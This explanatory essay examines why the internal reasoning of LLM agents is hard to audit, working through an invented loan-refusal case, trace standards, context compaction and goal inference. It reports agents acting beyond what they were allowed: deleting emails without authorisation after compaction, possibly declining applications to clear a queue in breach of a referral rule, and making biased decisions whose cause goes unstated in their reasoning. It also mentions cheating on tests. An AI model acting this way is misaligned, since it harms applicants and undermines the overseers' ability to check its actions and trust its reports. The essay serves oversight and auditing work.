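# Why the internal reasoning of LLM-based agents is hard to audit

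## What would an audit of an agent's reasoning have to establish?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. An LLM-based agent is such a model run by software in a loop, in which the model calls a tool, reads the result and acts again until it finishes the task or the software stops it. Businesses use agents to write code, handle customer support and do research, and agents can also process loan applications. When an agent's decision is disputed, an auditor has to show an outsider what happened, whether it complied with the rules and who was responsible. An audit of the agent's reasoning must also establish which considerations produced the decision. This is difficult because much of the decision-making happens inside the network without being written out, and the text the agent does produce may not accurately reflect how it made the decision.

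### How an agent arrives at an action

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for inspecting language models, gives the example of a Llama model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one layer at a time. The numbers at each layer are the model's activations. At every layer, the numbers for a token can draw on those for earlier tokens but not later ones. One run through all the layers is a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-token reply therefore takes 300 forward passes, each using only the text so far and the model's weights (the numbers it learned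 in training).

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is text for their own use, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes this text as working memory. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so when a calculation has too many steps for one pass, the model has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them back as input. Some of the reasoning on hard tasks must therefore appear in the text, though the text may still omit something relevant. Easier reasoning fits within the layers and need not be written down. A decision on a single loan application, with one division and two thresholds, is probably easy enough to make without written reasoning.

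A tool call is model output in a set format that names a tool and its inputs, such as a request for someone's credit report. The model only writes the request, and the software around it, called the harness or scaffold, carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* contrasts agents with workflows, in which programmers set the sequence of steps in code. A reviewer can read a workflow's steps from that code, but in an agent the model picks each next step, so the agent's code shows only which steps were possible.

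Goal decomposition means splitting an assigned task into subgoals. Prioritisation means ranking subgoals, constraints or cases when they compete. The decision path is the sequence of considerations and choices that actually led to an action, including options the agent dropped. Goal decomposition is sometimes visible as a by-product of delegation. Anthropic describes systems in which a central model breaks up a task and delegates the parts to other models, and the instructions to those models exist as text. An agent that works alone does not need to spell out its subgoals in this way, and its prioritisation may be visible only in its actions.

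### A declined loan application

Suppose a lender's agent handles a queue of loan applications with a deadline. The lender's policy is to decline applicants whose monthly debt payments exceed 43% of their income and to send those between 40% and 43% to a human. One applicant earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,050 toward debts, which is 41%. The agent fetches the credit report, computes the ratio, looks up the employer and declines the application. It writes "high debt and unstable employment" as its reason.

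The case is invented, but its details are ordinary. *What is a debt-to-income ratio?*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines the ratio as all monthly debt payments divided by monthly income before tax, and adds that limits vary by lender and by product. The 43% figure was once the ceiling for the general category of "qualified mortgages", US home loans that give lenders certain protections from liability. The CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* replaced that ceiling with thresholds based on price.

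An auditor can immediately prove from the action log that the agent broke the policy, because an application at 41% should have gone to a human. The log does not show why the agent did so, and the lender needs to know the reason to judge what else has gone wrong and for whom.

### Actions, stated reasons and computation

Evidence about the agent's actions comes mainly from the trace, which is the stored record of a run (prompts, outputs, tool calls, tool results and any written reasoning that the operator kept). The systems that the agent acted on also provide evidence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end its run by saying that it has booked the flight, but the real test is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In the loan case, the trace contains the four steps, and the lender's database shows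 whether the application is closed. Such records show a great deal about the order and timing of events. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study of how developers might observe an agent's reasoning, finds that conventional monitoring data can locate where and when an agent failed but offers little insight into why it gave a particular response.

The agent's stated reasons are a different kind of evidence, though they are often in the same file. They include the chain of thought, if there was one, and the reason the agent recorded for refusing. The model generates both token by token, like the rest of its output. They prove that the model wrote those words, but are only indirect evidence of what caused the decision.

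Establishing what the network computed requires its activations, which an ordinary trace does not contain. Researchers with access to the model can recover them by running it again on the same text, and Lincroft and colleagues explain two ways to use them. The logit lens translates the state of an intermediate layer into the tokens it is closest to, which gives a rough reading of the information present there. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding one from another run. If a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and an activation taken from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris", then that activation carried enough information to change the output. The difference matters for the loan because the logit lens might show that the network represented the employer's address even if the address had no effect on the refusal.

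### Audits, monitors and explanations

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough of this evidence for an audit. The paper's formal framework uses policy-relevant actions as its units, such as a database query, an approval or a hand-off to another agent, and leaves out most of the model's internal states. An audit on those terms could therefore reach a verdict on the declined application without establishing why the agent declined it.

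Live monitoring happens before an audit and has a different purpose. Korbak and colleagues describe a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that the operator can block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. Such a monitor might have stopped the refusal before the applicant heard of it. It can be useful even if it raises many false alarms, as long as checking them takes little effort. An auditor who has to tell a regulator or a court what happened must meet a stricter standard and also account for the actions that the monitor let through.

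The applicant receives a short explanation of why the lender refused, which the law requires in some fields. That explanation can be clear and relevant to lending and still misdescribe how the decision was made. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it leads the judge to trust the model without good reason.

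"High debt and unstable employment" is a highly plausible explanation that a human loan officer might have written, and a reviewer who finds it sensible has measured only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judgement to test faithfulness at all, because people who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. Those degrees are difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, points out that researchers have to rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

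For this reason, some audits do not assess faithfulness. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems built on language models, checks whether the stated reasons are consistent with the candidate's résumé and the permissions in force, but not whether they represent the model's internal computation. The same check on the loan would compare the stated reason with the credit report and the employer record. It could expose a fabricated reason, but it would miss one that was true of the applicant and did not affect the decision.

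A correct decision would not have settled the matter either. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) starts from the observation that correct outputs can rest on improper support, such as an outdated memory or a retrieved document that is relevant to the task but does not authorize the action. If the agent had referred the applicant to a human because of where the employer is based, the log would have looked flawless.

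### Three decision paths behind one refusal

The agent may have refused because it treated the applicant's patchy employment history as sufficient grounds, with the 41% as support. If so, its written reason is roughly faithful, and the fault is that it applied its own test when the policy called for a human.

The agent may instead have refused the application because of the deadline, since a refusal closes a case and a referral leaves it waiting for somebody else. If it put clearing the queue above the referral rule, it prioritised wrongly, and the reasons it gave about debt and employment are a respectable justification for a choice that had other causes. In that case, other borderline applicants in the same queue have probably been refused too.

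The remaining possibility is that the employer's location changed the decision without appearing in the stated reason. The lookup could have added an address to the model's input along with the facts about the job. Location can be a proxy for ethnicity or class, so the lender might be facing a pattern of discrimination rather than a procedural lapse.

Experiments with loan decisions suggest that this last path is plausible. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one attribute, and looked for attributes that changed the decision but were rarely cited in the models' reasoning. In one pair with identical finances, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model's reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable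 concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, yet religion was cited as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

The team found small effects in the loan task, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. The method does not determine whether a given factor is improper. In a parallel test on hiring, geographic proximity also influenced decisions, but the models discussed it openly.

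All three paths produce the same tool calls, ratio, refusal and five-word justification. To tell which one the agent followed, an auditor would first need the exact text the model received, including the policy, the deadline and everything the lookup returned, along with the model's version and settings. That material might settle the case early. If the referral rule never reached the model, the agent cannot have ranked anything above it. If the lookup returned no address, the auditor can rule out location unless it came from the credit report.

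The auditor could use the inputs to make counterfactual reruns, which repeat the case with one input changed. If employment was decisive, a steadier employment history should remove the refusal. An empty queue should remove it if the deadline was decisive, and a different address should remove it if location was. A single rerun of each would prove little, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. The auditor would also have to repeat the unchanged case and compare how often each version ends in refusal. Even many reruns of one application might not be enough to detect an effect as small as the one Arcuschin and colleagues measured, and the auditor would need hundreds or thousands of matched pairs. Those pairs could establish that location affects the agent's decisions in general, but the auditor could still only estimate the probability that it affected this refusal.

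The auditor could use any chain of thought from before the refusal to find leads. If it mentioned the deadline, for example, the auditor would know which rerun to try first. Asking the agent afterwards is a weaker substitute because the question changes the input and, as Rombaut and colleagues warn, can change the behaviour under study. With access to the activations, the auditor could test more directly whether information about the address contributed to the refusal, but whoever holds the model's weights would have to agree to provide that access.

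The auditor would also have to account for how considerations combine. If the agent refuses only when the deadline is close and the employment record is weak, changing either one removes the refusal, so separate tests show that both matter. If either is enough for a refusal, changing one at a time has no effect, even though both considerations contributed. The auditor would see the same result if neither consideration mattered. To tell these two cases apart, the auditor could change both inputs at once and see whether the refusal disappears.

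## Why can one record fit several goals and decision paths?

The program that runs an agent can split a task into parts and rank them, or the model can do this in a written plan or inside its network. The ranking can also shift when the model's input text changes. Each of these processes leaves a different record, with very little about the options the agent dropped. Auditors can't recover the missing information from the agent's actions, because agents with different goals often act alike.

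### Plans in code and plans in text

Hierarchical task network planning is older than language models, and *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a forerunner of the paper's own language for auditable agent plans. In this kind of planning, a program breaks each high-level goal into smaller ones until it reaches actions it can carry out. People write the rules for breaking down goals, so a reviewer can work out from the rules which decompositions were possible and why the program chose one.

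Agents built on language models moved much of this work into text. ReAct, a design from 2022, has the model alternate between writing a thought and taking an action, so that it can reconsider after every tool result. A loan agent might write that the ratio is 41% and that it should check the employer next. An auditor can read the thought written before each action, but has no overall plan to compare the steps with. Plan-then-execute designs have the model write out all the steps before it starts. If the plan includes "refer borderline cases" and no referral follows, the auditor can see where the agent departed from the plan. Neither design requires the model to list the other plans it could have followed.

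A visible plan may also not show what information each step received. Some frameworks lay out an agent's workflow as a graph of decisions and tool calls, but Guan and colleagues argue that they still assemble the prompts and memory out of view. A developer who gets a strange result at step 7 of 10 cannot easily tell what step 7 received. In NormCode, each step gets only the inputs that the plan names for it, so the developer can see what step 7 received but not what the model did with it.

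Developers can build their own agents on the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The harness includes tools the model can use to keep a to-do list, and every change to the list appears in the trace as a tool call. The model marks items as pending, in progress or completed, and deletes those it no longer needs. An auditor could therefore see an agent drop a subgoal if the agent had written it down first. According to Anthropic's *todo tracking*, however, the tools are on by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list unless developers ask for one, so by default the more capable models leave less evidence of how they divided a task.

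The model can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which are separate agents with their own conversations. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model decides when to start them and how many. It passes on only the instruction it writes, unless it copies the whole conversation across, and it gets back only the subagent's final message. The harness stores the subagent's transcript in a separate file. If a subagent had checked the employer in the loan case and reported "unstable", the main conversation would contain that word but not the evidence for it. The instruction would show what the main agent delegated, but not why, or how else it had considered dividing the work.

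Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a further arrangement, added that year, in which Claude writes a program to coordinate the subagents. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model decides turn by turn what to assign to ordinary subagents, whereas here the script holds the plan, along with the loops, branches and intermediate results. The harness saves the script of every run, so a reviewer can read it or compare it with an earlier one. The lender's referral rule could be a line of code, and a reviewer could easily see whether it was there. The script is a much better record of goal decomposition than a conversation, but it shows only the plan the model settled on, and the subagents it starts still make their own choices.

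### Choices inside the network

Rombaut and colleagues point out that an agent that acts without written reasoning leaves no transcript of its decision. The nearest thing to a list of rejected options is the network's set of probabilities for the next token. If the network gave "decline" a probability of 0.55 and "refer" 0.40, an auditor with those numbers would know that referral had been a serious candidate. An ordinary trace keeps only the token the software picked, and even the full set of probabilities would not explain why one option was more probable. Models with recurrent depth pass data through the same layers several times before writing anything, so they can do more of this work without recording it.

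Rombaut and colleagues tried to reconstruct the missing reasoning with a system called Watson. It gives a second copy of the model the original input and output, and has it write reasoning that would lead from one to the other. Watson repeats this because several lines of reasoning can end in the same answer. To filter these, it masks each part of the prompt in turn and measures how much the probabilities of the original output change. Another model then judges whether each line of reasoning relies on the parts that affected the output.

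In the loan case, this filter could rule out an explanation based on employment if masking the employment record barely changed the output. But it could not distinguish between explanations that rely on the same parts of the prompt. For example, the deadline might have mattered because the agent ranked closing cases above the referral rule, or because it misread the deadline as permission to skip referrals. Masking the deadline would have the same effect either way, so both explanations would pass.

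### Changes of context

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When a long run approaches that limit, most harnesses have a model summarise the work so far, then replace the original text with the summary. Developers call this compaction. Compaction can change an agent's priorities without the agent deciding to change them, because a rule missing from the summary no longer affects what the model does.

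*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) demonstrated this with an agent that had to suggest emails for deletion. The user told it "don't act until I tell you to", and in 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary. Restating it after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the missing instruction accounted for much, but not all, of the problem. In broader tests, the summarisers kept an average of only 17% of such instructions that the researchers had inserted into long conversations.

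Summaries seem to lose rules about conduct more readily than descriptions of the task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries dropped 6% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. In a separate programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5. The paper suggests that a model writing a summary mainly keeps what is needed to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules. The study did not find that the losses caused the cheating, which had begun before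 the first summary.

This creates another possible decision path for the loan agent, one that an auditor cannot distinguish from the others using the action log. The referral rule may have been in the instructions at the start of the queue but gone by the time the agent reached this applicant. An auditor could quickly check this by reading the summary, but some providers do not make it readable. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that carries forward earlier state and reasoning, and the company says the item is not meant for people to interpret. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* likewise tells developers to treat the compacted content as opaque. A lender using such a service could keep both the original instructions and the encrypted item and still be unable to show whether compaction had preserved the rule.

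Text can also enter the context partway through a run. Many agents search a store of saved notes and add the best matches to the prompt. A trace that includes the results shows which notes the model received, but usually not which ones the search left out. If the referral rule was in one of those, the model didn't receive it because of how the search was worded. Instructions can also come from another agent. A coordinating agent might tell the loan agent to finish the queue by five o'clock, and the loan agent's trace would contain the order but not the reasoning behind it. Because another model set that priority, an auditor would need that model's trace as well.

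### What a refusal reveals about the goal

When the record of the choice is missing, an auditor can ask which goal would best explain the agent's actions. Suppose the goal can only be to follow the policy or to clear the queue. Before looking at the case, the auditor gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. An agent that follows the policy will still sometimes decline a borderline applicant without a referral, because it misreads something or loses an instruction. The auditor puts the chance of such a decline at 0.2 for this agent and 0.8 for one that is clearing the queue. All four numbers are invented.

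Bayes' rule combines them. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the chance that it would have produced the observed action, then divides by the total for all candidates:

P(clear the queue | one decline) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

An improper refusal is four times as likely under the goal "clear the queue" as under "follow the policy", so each independent refusal multiplies the odds of "clear the queue" by four. The odds start at 1 to 9. One refusal raises them to 4 to 9, which triples the probability of "clear the queue" but still leaves "follow the policy" more than twice as likely. Three refusals raise them to 64 to 9, a probability of about 0.88.

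That result depends heavily on the auditor's prior probability for each goal. An auditor who gave "clear the queue" a prior of 0.01 would raise it to 0.04 after one decline and to 0.39 after three. Two careful auditors who start with different priors could read the same log and disagree about which goal is more likely.

It also depends on the declines being independent, which compaction can easily prevent. Suppose that in a fifth of all runs the summary loses the referral rule early on, and a policy-following agent then declines every borderline applicant, but in the other runs it never makes this mistake. That agent has a 0.2 chance of declining three in a row, compared with 0.008 if its errors were independent. If a queue-clearing agent's declines remain independent, its chance of producing all three is 0.8 cubed, or about 0.51. The probability that the agent's goal is to clear the queue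 is then 0.22, lower than after a single decline. An auditor who counted the three declines as separate evidence would wrongly have put it at about 0.88.

Many actions carry no information about the goal. Both versions of the loan agent have to fetch the credit report, so seeing the agent fetch it doesn't change the odds between them. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether language models can infer a goal from observed actions, describes an example from a block-stacking puzzle. In one response, a model gave every candidate goal the same likelihood because the single action it had seen did not distinguish between them. A long trace can consist mostly of such actions and so reveal little about the goal.

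Some goals can't be told apart using the available evidence. An agent might follow the policy except when less than an hour remains before the deadline. If every logged case had at least an hour left, this agent and a fully compliant one would have taken each logged action with the same probability. The log would then not change the auditor's estimate of which agent produced it, however many cases it contained.

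### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem since well before language-model agents existed. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to outcomes or actions, and a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Normally a system starts with a reward function and learns a policy that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from behaviour.

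*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and found that there are many. One is a reward of zero for everything, under which no action is better than another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that this reward is consistent with any behaviour if the agent may leave out some of its equally good actions. Ng and Russell proposed rules of thumb for choosing among the possible rewards, such as preferring the one under which the observed policy most clearly beats the alternatives. Another, explained in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a penalty that favours simple rewards with non-zero values in only a few states.

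*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later described the ambiguity exactly for three common models of how an agent acts, including one that always acts optimally and one that picks better actions more often without always picking the best. For an agent of the second kind, two reward functions produce the same behaviour in an environment if and only if two kinds of change can turn one into the other. One kind adds a bonus for entering a state and takes back a matching amount on leaving it. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. That average depends on how likely each result is, so two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different actions in another.

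These results assume that the auditor knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It represents an agent as a reward function R and a planner p that converts rewards into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Even if an observer knows π completely and can predict every action, for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into π. This is because a planner could ignore the reward and always return π.

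Even if we knew the loan agent's full behaviour, it might fit several explanations equally well. The agent could be competent and have the goal of clearing the queue. It could have the goal of following the policy but fail at planning near deadlines. It could have no goal and carry out a fixed list of responses. It could also have the goal of keeping cases open and a planner that always picks the worst action for that goal. This last agent would act exactly like the first, because the reversed goal and the reversed planner cancel out.

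Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of the paper arguing that choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the agent's goal. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and decision process together. Describing an agent that ignores its reward takes little more than describing its behaviour, so this is among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the goal and the decision process adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite. A realistic account has to specify where the agent's planning goes wrong and by how much, which they argue makes it longer. This last claim is a conjecture with supporting arguments, and the results on simplicity also assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

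The paper is about human preferences, but its proof does not rely on the agent being human. It concludes that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. People constantly make such assumptions about each other. An auditor also makes a sensible one when dismissing the idea that the loan agent is trying to keep cases open and failing every time.

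### Narrowing the field

Auditors can usually get more than a bare log, and in theory the extra evidence can reduce the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish ambiguity caused by irrational planning from ambiguity caused by observing an agent in too few situations. If the agent acts optimally, observing it in a sufficiently varied set of environments removes the second kind. This approach suits software agents because an auditor can put them into situations that would be expensive or unethical to arrange for a person.

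The most useful tests are those where the candidate goals would lead to different actions. For example, the auditor could change the loan system so that a referral closes a case as quickly as a refusal. An agent whose goal is to clear the queue would then have no reason to prefer refusals, while one that treats weak employment as sufficient grounds for refusal would continue to refuse. Counterfactual reruns of the original case apply the same logic on a smaller scale. These tests can also reveal conditional goals, such as the exception for the last hour before a deadline, but only if the auditor thinks to include the condition.

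Evidence of competence also helps. If the agent calculates ratios correctly, has the referral rule in its context and applies it whenever the queue is empty, an honest mistake becomes a much less likely explanation for the refusal. If the auditor lowers the chance of an improper decline under "follow the policy" from 0.2 to 0.02, a single refusal raises the probability of "clear the queue" from 0.1 to about 0.82, nearly as much as three refusals did with the original numbers. The weak point is the assumption that competence in the tests carries over to the disputed case, where the agent may have been working from a summary without the rule.

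*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning directly to a language model. The researchers trained a model to produce less toxic text, then tried to recover the objective from its outputs. They compared its responses with the original model's responses to the same prompts, and treated each pair as evidence that the new objective favours one response over the other. Their method keeps a probability distribution over many reward functions rather than choosing one, and updates it in rounds. The spread of the distribution shows how much ambiguity remains. If it widens after new evidence, the evidence may conflict or the assumed form of the reward may be wrong. As a final check, the researchers trained the original model with the inferred reward, which reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

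That is good evidence that behaviour can reveal an objective under very favourable conditions. The researchers had chosen the objective themselves, so they could verify the answer. They also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features from a fixed text encoder, and they studied single short responses rather than long runs with tools. A narrower distribution shows that the evidence favours some rewards of this form over others, but it would not reveal that the real objective had a different form.

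Other attempts borrow from psychology. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) draws on formal models of how people infer each other's goals from actions and speech, and suggests them as another benchmark for the rewards a model has learned. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's behaviour in a grid world and also examines its internal maps. It is more doubtful about relying on behaviour alone, citing work showing that behavioural measures work poorly when goals are coarse or underspecified, or when several agents interact. It also considers the assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning unlikely to hold for language model agents.

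### Whether there is a goal to recover

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that an agent has a definite goal at all, which this section has assumed so far. People can explain a dog's behaviour by its beliefs and goals because they already know roughly what drives a dog, such as food and safety. The paper argues that it is unclear what drives a language model has, or whether it has any. An observer has to guess the model's beliefs and goals together from the same behaviour, and many combinations fit. In a conversation it is also hard to tell a model's actions from its assertions, since both are text.

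On this view, the loan agent may have no fixed preference between following the policy and clearing the queue. Its training produced many tendencies, and the wording of the prompt determines which ones prevail. The agent might refer a borderline applicant when the policy comes last in its context, and decline the same applicant when the deadline comes last. No single ranking of goals would then describe the agent accurately, so it would be a mistake to search for one. The objection is serious for any system whose behaviour varies with irrelevant changes in wording. The religion experiment with loan applications showed that a current model's behaviour can vary in this way.

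We can reasonably attribute a goal to an agent without assuming that the goal is stored anywhere in its network. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated beliefs and goals as a way of predicting behaviour. Researchers have since built a formal measure on that idea, which scores an agent by how well an assumed set of preferences predicts its actions, so having a goal becomes a matter of degree. If "clear the queue" correctly predicts what the loan agent does with new applicants under new deadlines, the description is useful to the lender whatever is happening inside the network. This approach works better for agents that use tools than for chatbots, because the agents' actions can contradict what they say. If no such description predicts the agent well, the lender can still use counterfactual reruns.

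## What do logs and replays show?

A counterfactual rerun, which repeats a run with one thing changed, needs a record of the original run. Under current tracing standards, that record may hold little more than the names and times of the agent's steps. With a fuller record, an auditor can do the rerun, check whether the agent followed rules and look for the step that went wrong, but still has to infer why the agent acted as it did.

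### What a trace contains

Engineers build traces from spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Spans can nest, so the span for a whole run contains the spans for the calls made during it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, wrote conventions for the spans of generative AI systems. The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) found in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they were still in development on August 21 and had no official release.

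OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* always require only one field for a tool call, the operation name, which is "execute_tool". They recommend recording which tool it was, but the arguments and result are recorded only if the operator opts in. For the run as a whole, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require the operation and the model's provider, and make the messages, system instructions and list of available tools opt-in. OpenTelemetry explains that this content is often large and sensitive, and that privacy rules may restrict who can see it. For production systems, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, with a reference in the span.

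With the default settings, the part of the loan agent's trace that covers the disputed applicant might look like this:

```
invoke_agent  loan_agent                   (whole queue)
 ├─ chat                                   1.6 s
 ├─ execute_tool  get_credit_report        0.7 s
 ├─ chat                                   1.2 s
 ├─ execute_tool  compute_ratio            0.1 s
 ├─ chat                                   1.1 s
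 ├─ execute_tool  look_up_employer         0.9 s
 ├─ chat                                   2.3 s
 └─ execute_tool  decline_application      0.2 s
```

"Chat" is OpenTelemetry's name for a model call. The trace gives the order of events and shows that the longest model call came just before the refusal. It contains neither the 41% ratio nor the reason the agent wrote. Switching on all the optional content would answer more of the auditor's questions:

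| Question | Default trace | With all content |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools did the agent call, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| What was the applicant's ratio? | No | Yes |
| Did the model's input include the referral rule? | No | Yes, unless an encrypted summary replaced it |
| Did the agent have a tool for referring cases? | No | Yes |
| Did the agent consider a referral? | No | Only if it wrote about one |
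| Why did it decline? | No | Only the stated reason |

Even the role of a model call can be unclear. *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, April 2026) describes a research agent whose trace begins with a model call that might be planning, reasoning or a first attempt at the answer. The difference matters for repairs, because a developer would fix a bad plan with a new prompt but stale data with a better tool. The proposal gives planning its own span, and by August Wang listed "plan" among the operations in the conventions. But the proposal limits these spans to software with an explicit planning step. If the loan agent decides what to do next within an ordinary model call, its trace will have no plan span.

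Some systems do record the options an agent passed over. *Brain API* (2026) describes a control layer that ranks candidate actions, takes the highest one that policy allows and saves the ranking. Its records contained the answers to all six questions the researchers expected an auditor to ask, while an ordinary log of approved and rejected requests contained the answers to two. The researchers could also work out the choice from the record alone for all ten decisions they checked. A record like this could show that "refer" ranked below "decline" for the loan applicant, but not the reason for that ranking.

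### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues set out what a record must contain for an audit to reach a defensible verdict. They write the verdict as a tuple, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and each element depends on a different property of the record:

| Element | Property | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | Action recoverability | The refusal, with its inputs and result |
| c, the context | Lifecycle coverage | Retries, failed referrals and approvals before the refusal |
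| ν, comply or violate | Policy checkability | Whether the record can settle if the agent broke the referral rule |
| r, who was responsible | Responsibility attribution | The chain from the refusal back to whoever set the task |
| σ, the integrity guarantee | Evidence integrity | Protection against later changes to the log |

Action recoverability has two measures, coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity is the share of necessary fields recorded for each of those actions, averaged across them. The default trace includes all four of the loan agent's tool calls, so its coverage is 100%. If reconstructing a call requires its name, time, arguments and result, the trace has two of the four fields and its fidelity is 50%.

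Lifecycle coverage matters because the meaning of an action can depend on its context. Suppose the loan agent first tried to refer the applicant, received an error because the reviewers' queue was full, and only then declined the application. A log of only successful calls would show the refusal but not the failed referral, and the auditor would blame the agent's priorities for a refusal partly caused by a fault in the lender's software.

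For policy checkability, the framework allows a third outcome besides "comply" and "violate". A policy π is undecidable, written ⊥, if the record can't show whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues prove that if π requires a field that is missing from every step that could be relevant to π, then π is undecidable however many events the log contains. They acknowledge that this isn't a deep result, and it follows almost directly from what "required" means. In practice, leaving one field out of a log's design can make a rule uncheckable for every case the agent handles.

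To check the referral rule, an auditor needs two fields, the applicant's ratio and whether a human made the decision. The default trace lacks the ratio, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the agent followed the rule for this applicant or any other. Adding the ratio is not enough if human reviewers enter their refusals through the same tool and the log doesn't record who used it. A refusal at 41% could then be the agent's violation or a reviewer's legitimate decision. The auditor may be able to find a missing field in another system, such as the lender's database, but can't recover it by analyzing the log.

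The framework covers only structural policies, which a program can check from recorded fields, such as "A human decides every application between 40% and 43%." No field in an action log shows whether an agent followed a rule about reasons, such as "The deadline must not influence a refusal."

### Costs and gaps in practice

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of measurements, all made with tools they developed. One tool scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 64% of which involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings are indirect evidence about auditability, and the counts are uncertain. Only 134 of the 617 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automated triage dismissed 615 of its 680 raw findings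 as likely false positives.

There is more direct evidence on how much record-keeping slows an agent. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. It also writes a signed record that includes a hash of the previous record, a short code computed from its contents, so altering an entry later breaks the chain. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model call takes between 1 and 30 seconds, so the added delay is a poor reason to keep weak records. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These figures don't include the storage the records need, and Aegis captures the component that made a call more reliably than the chain of agents that led to it. A signature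 also can't show that a record was accurate when Aegis signed it.

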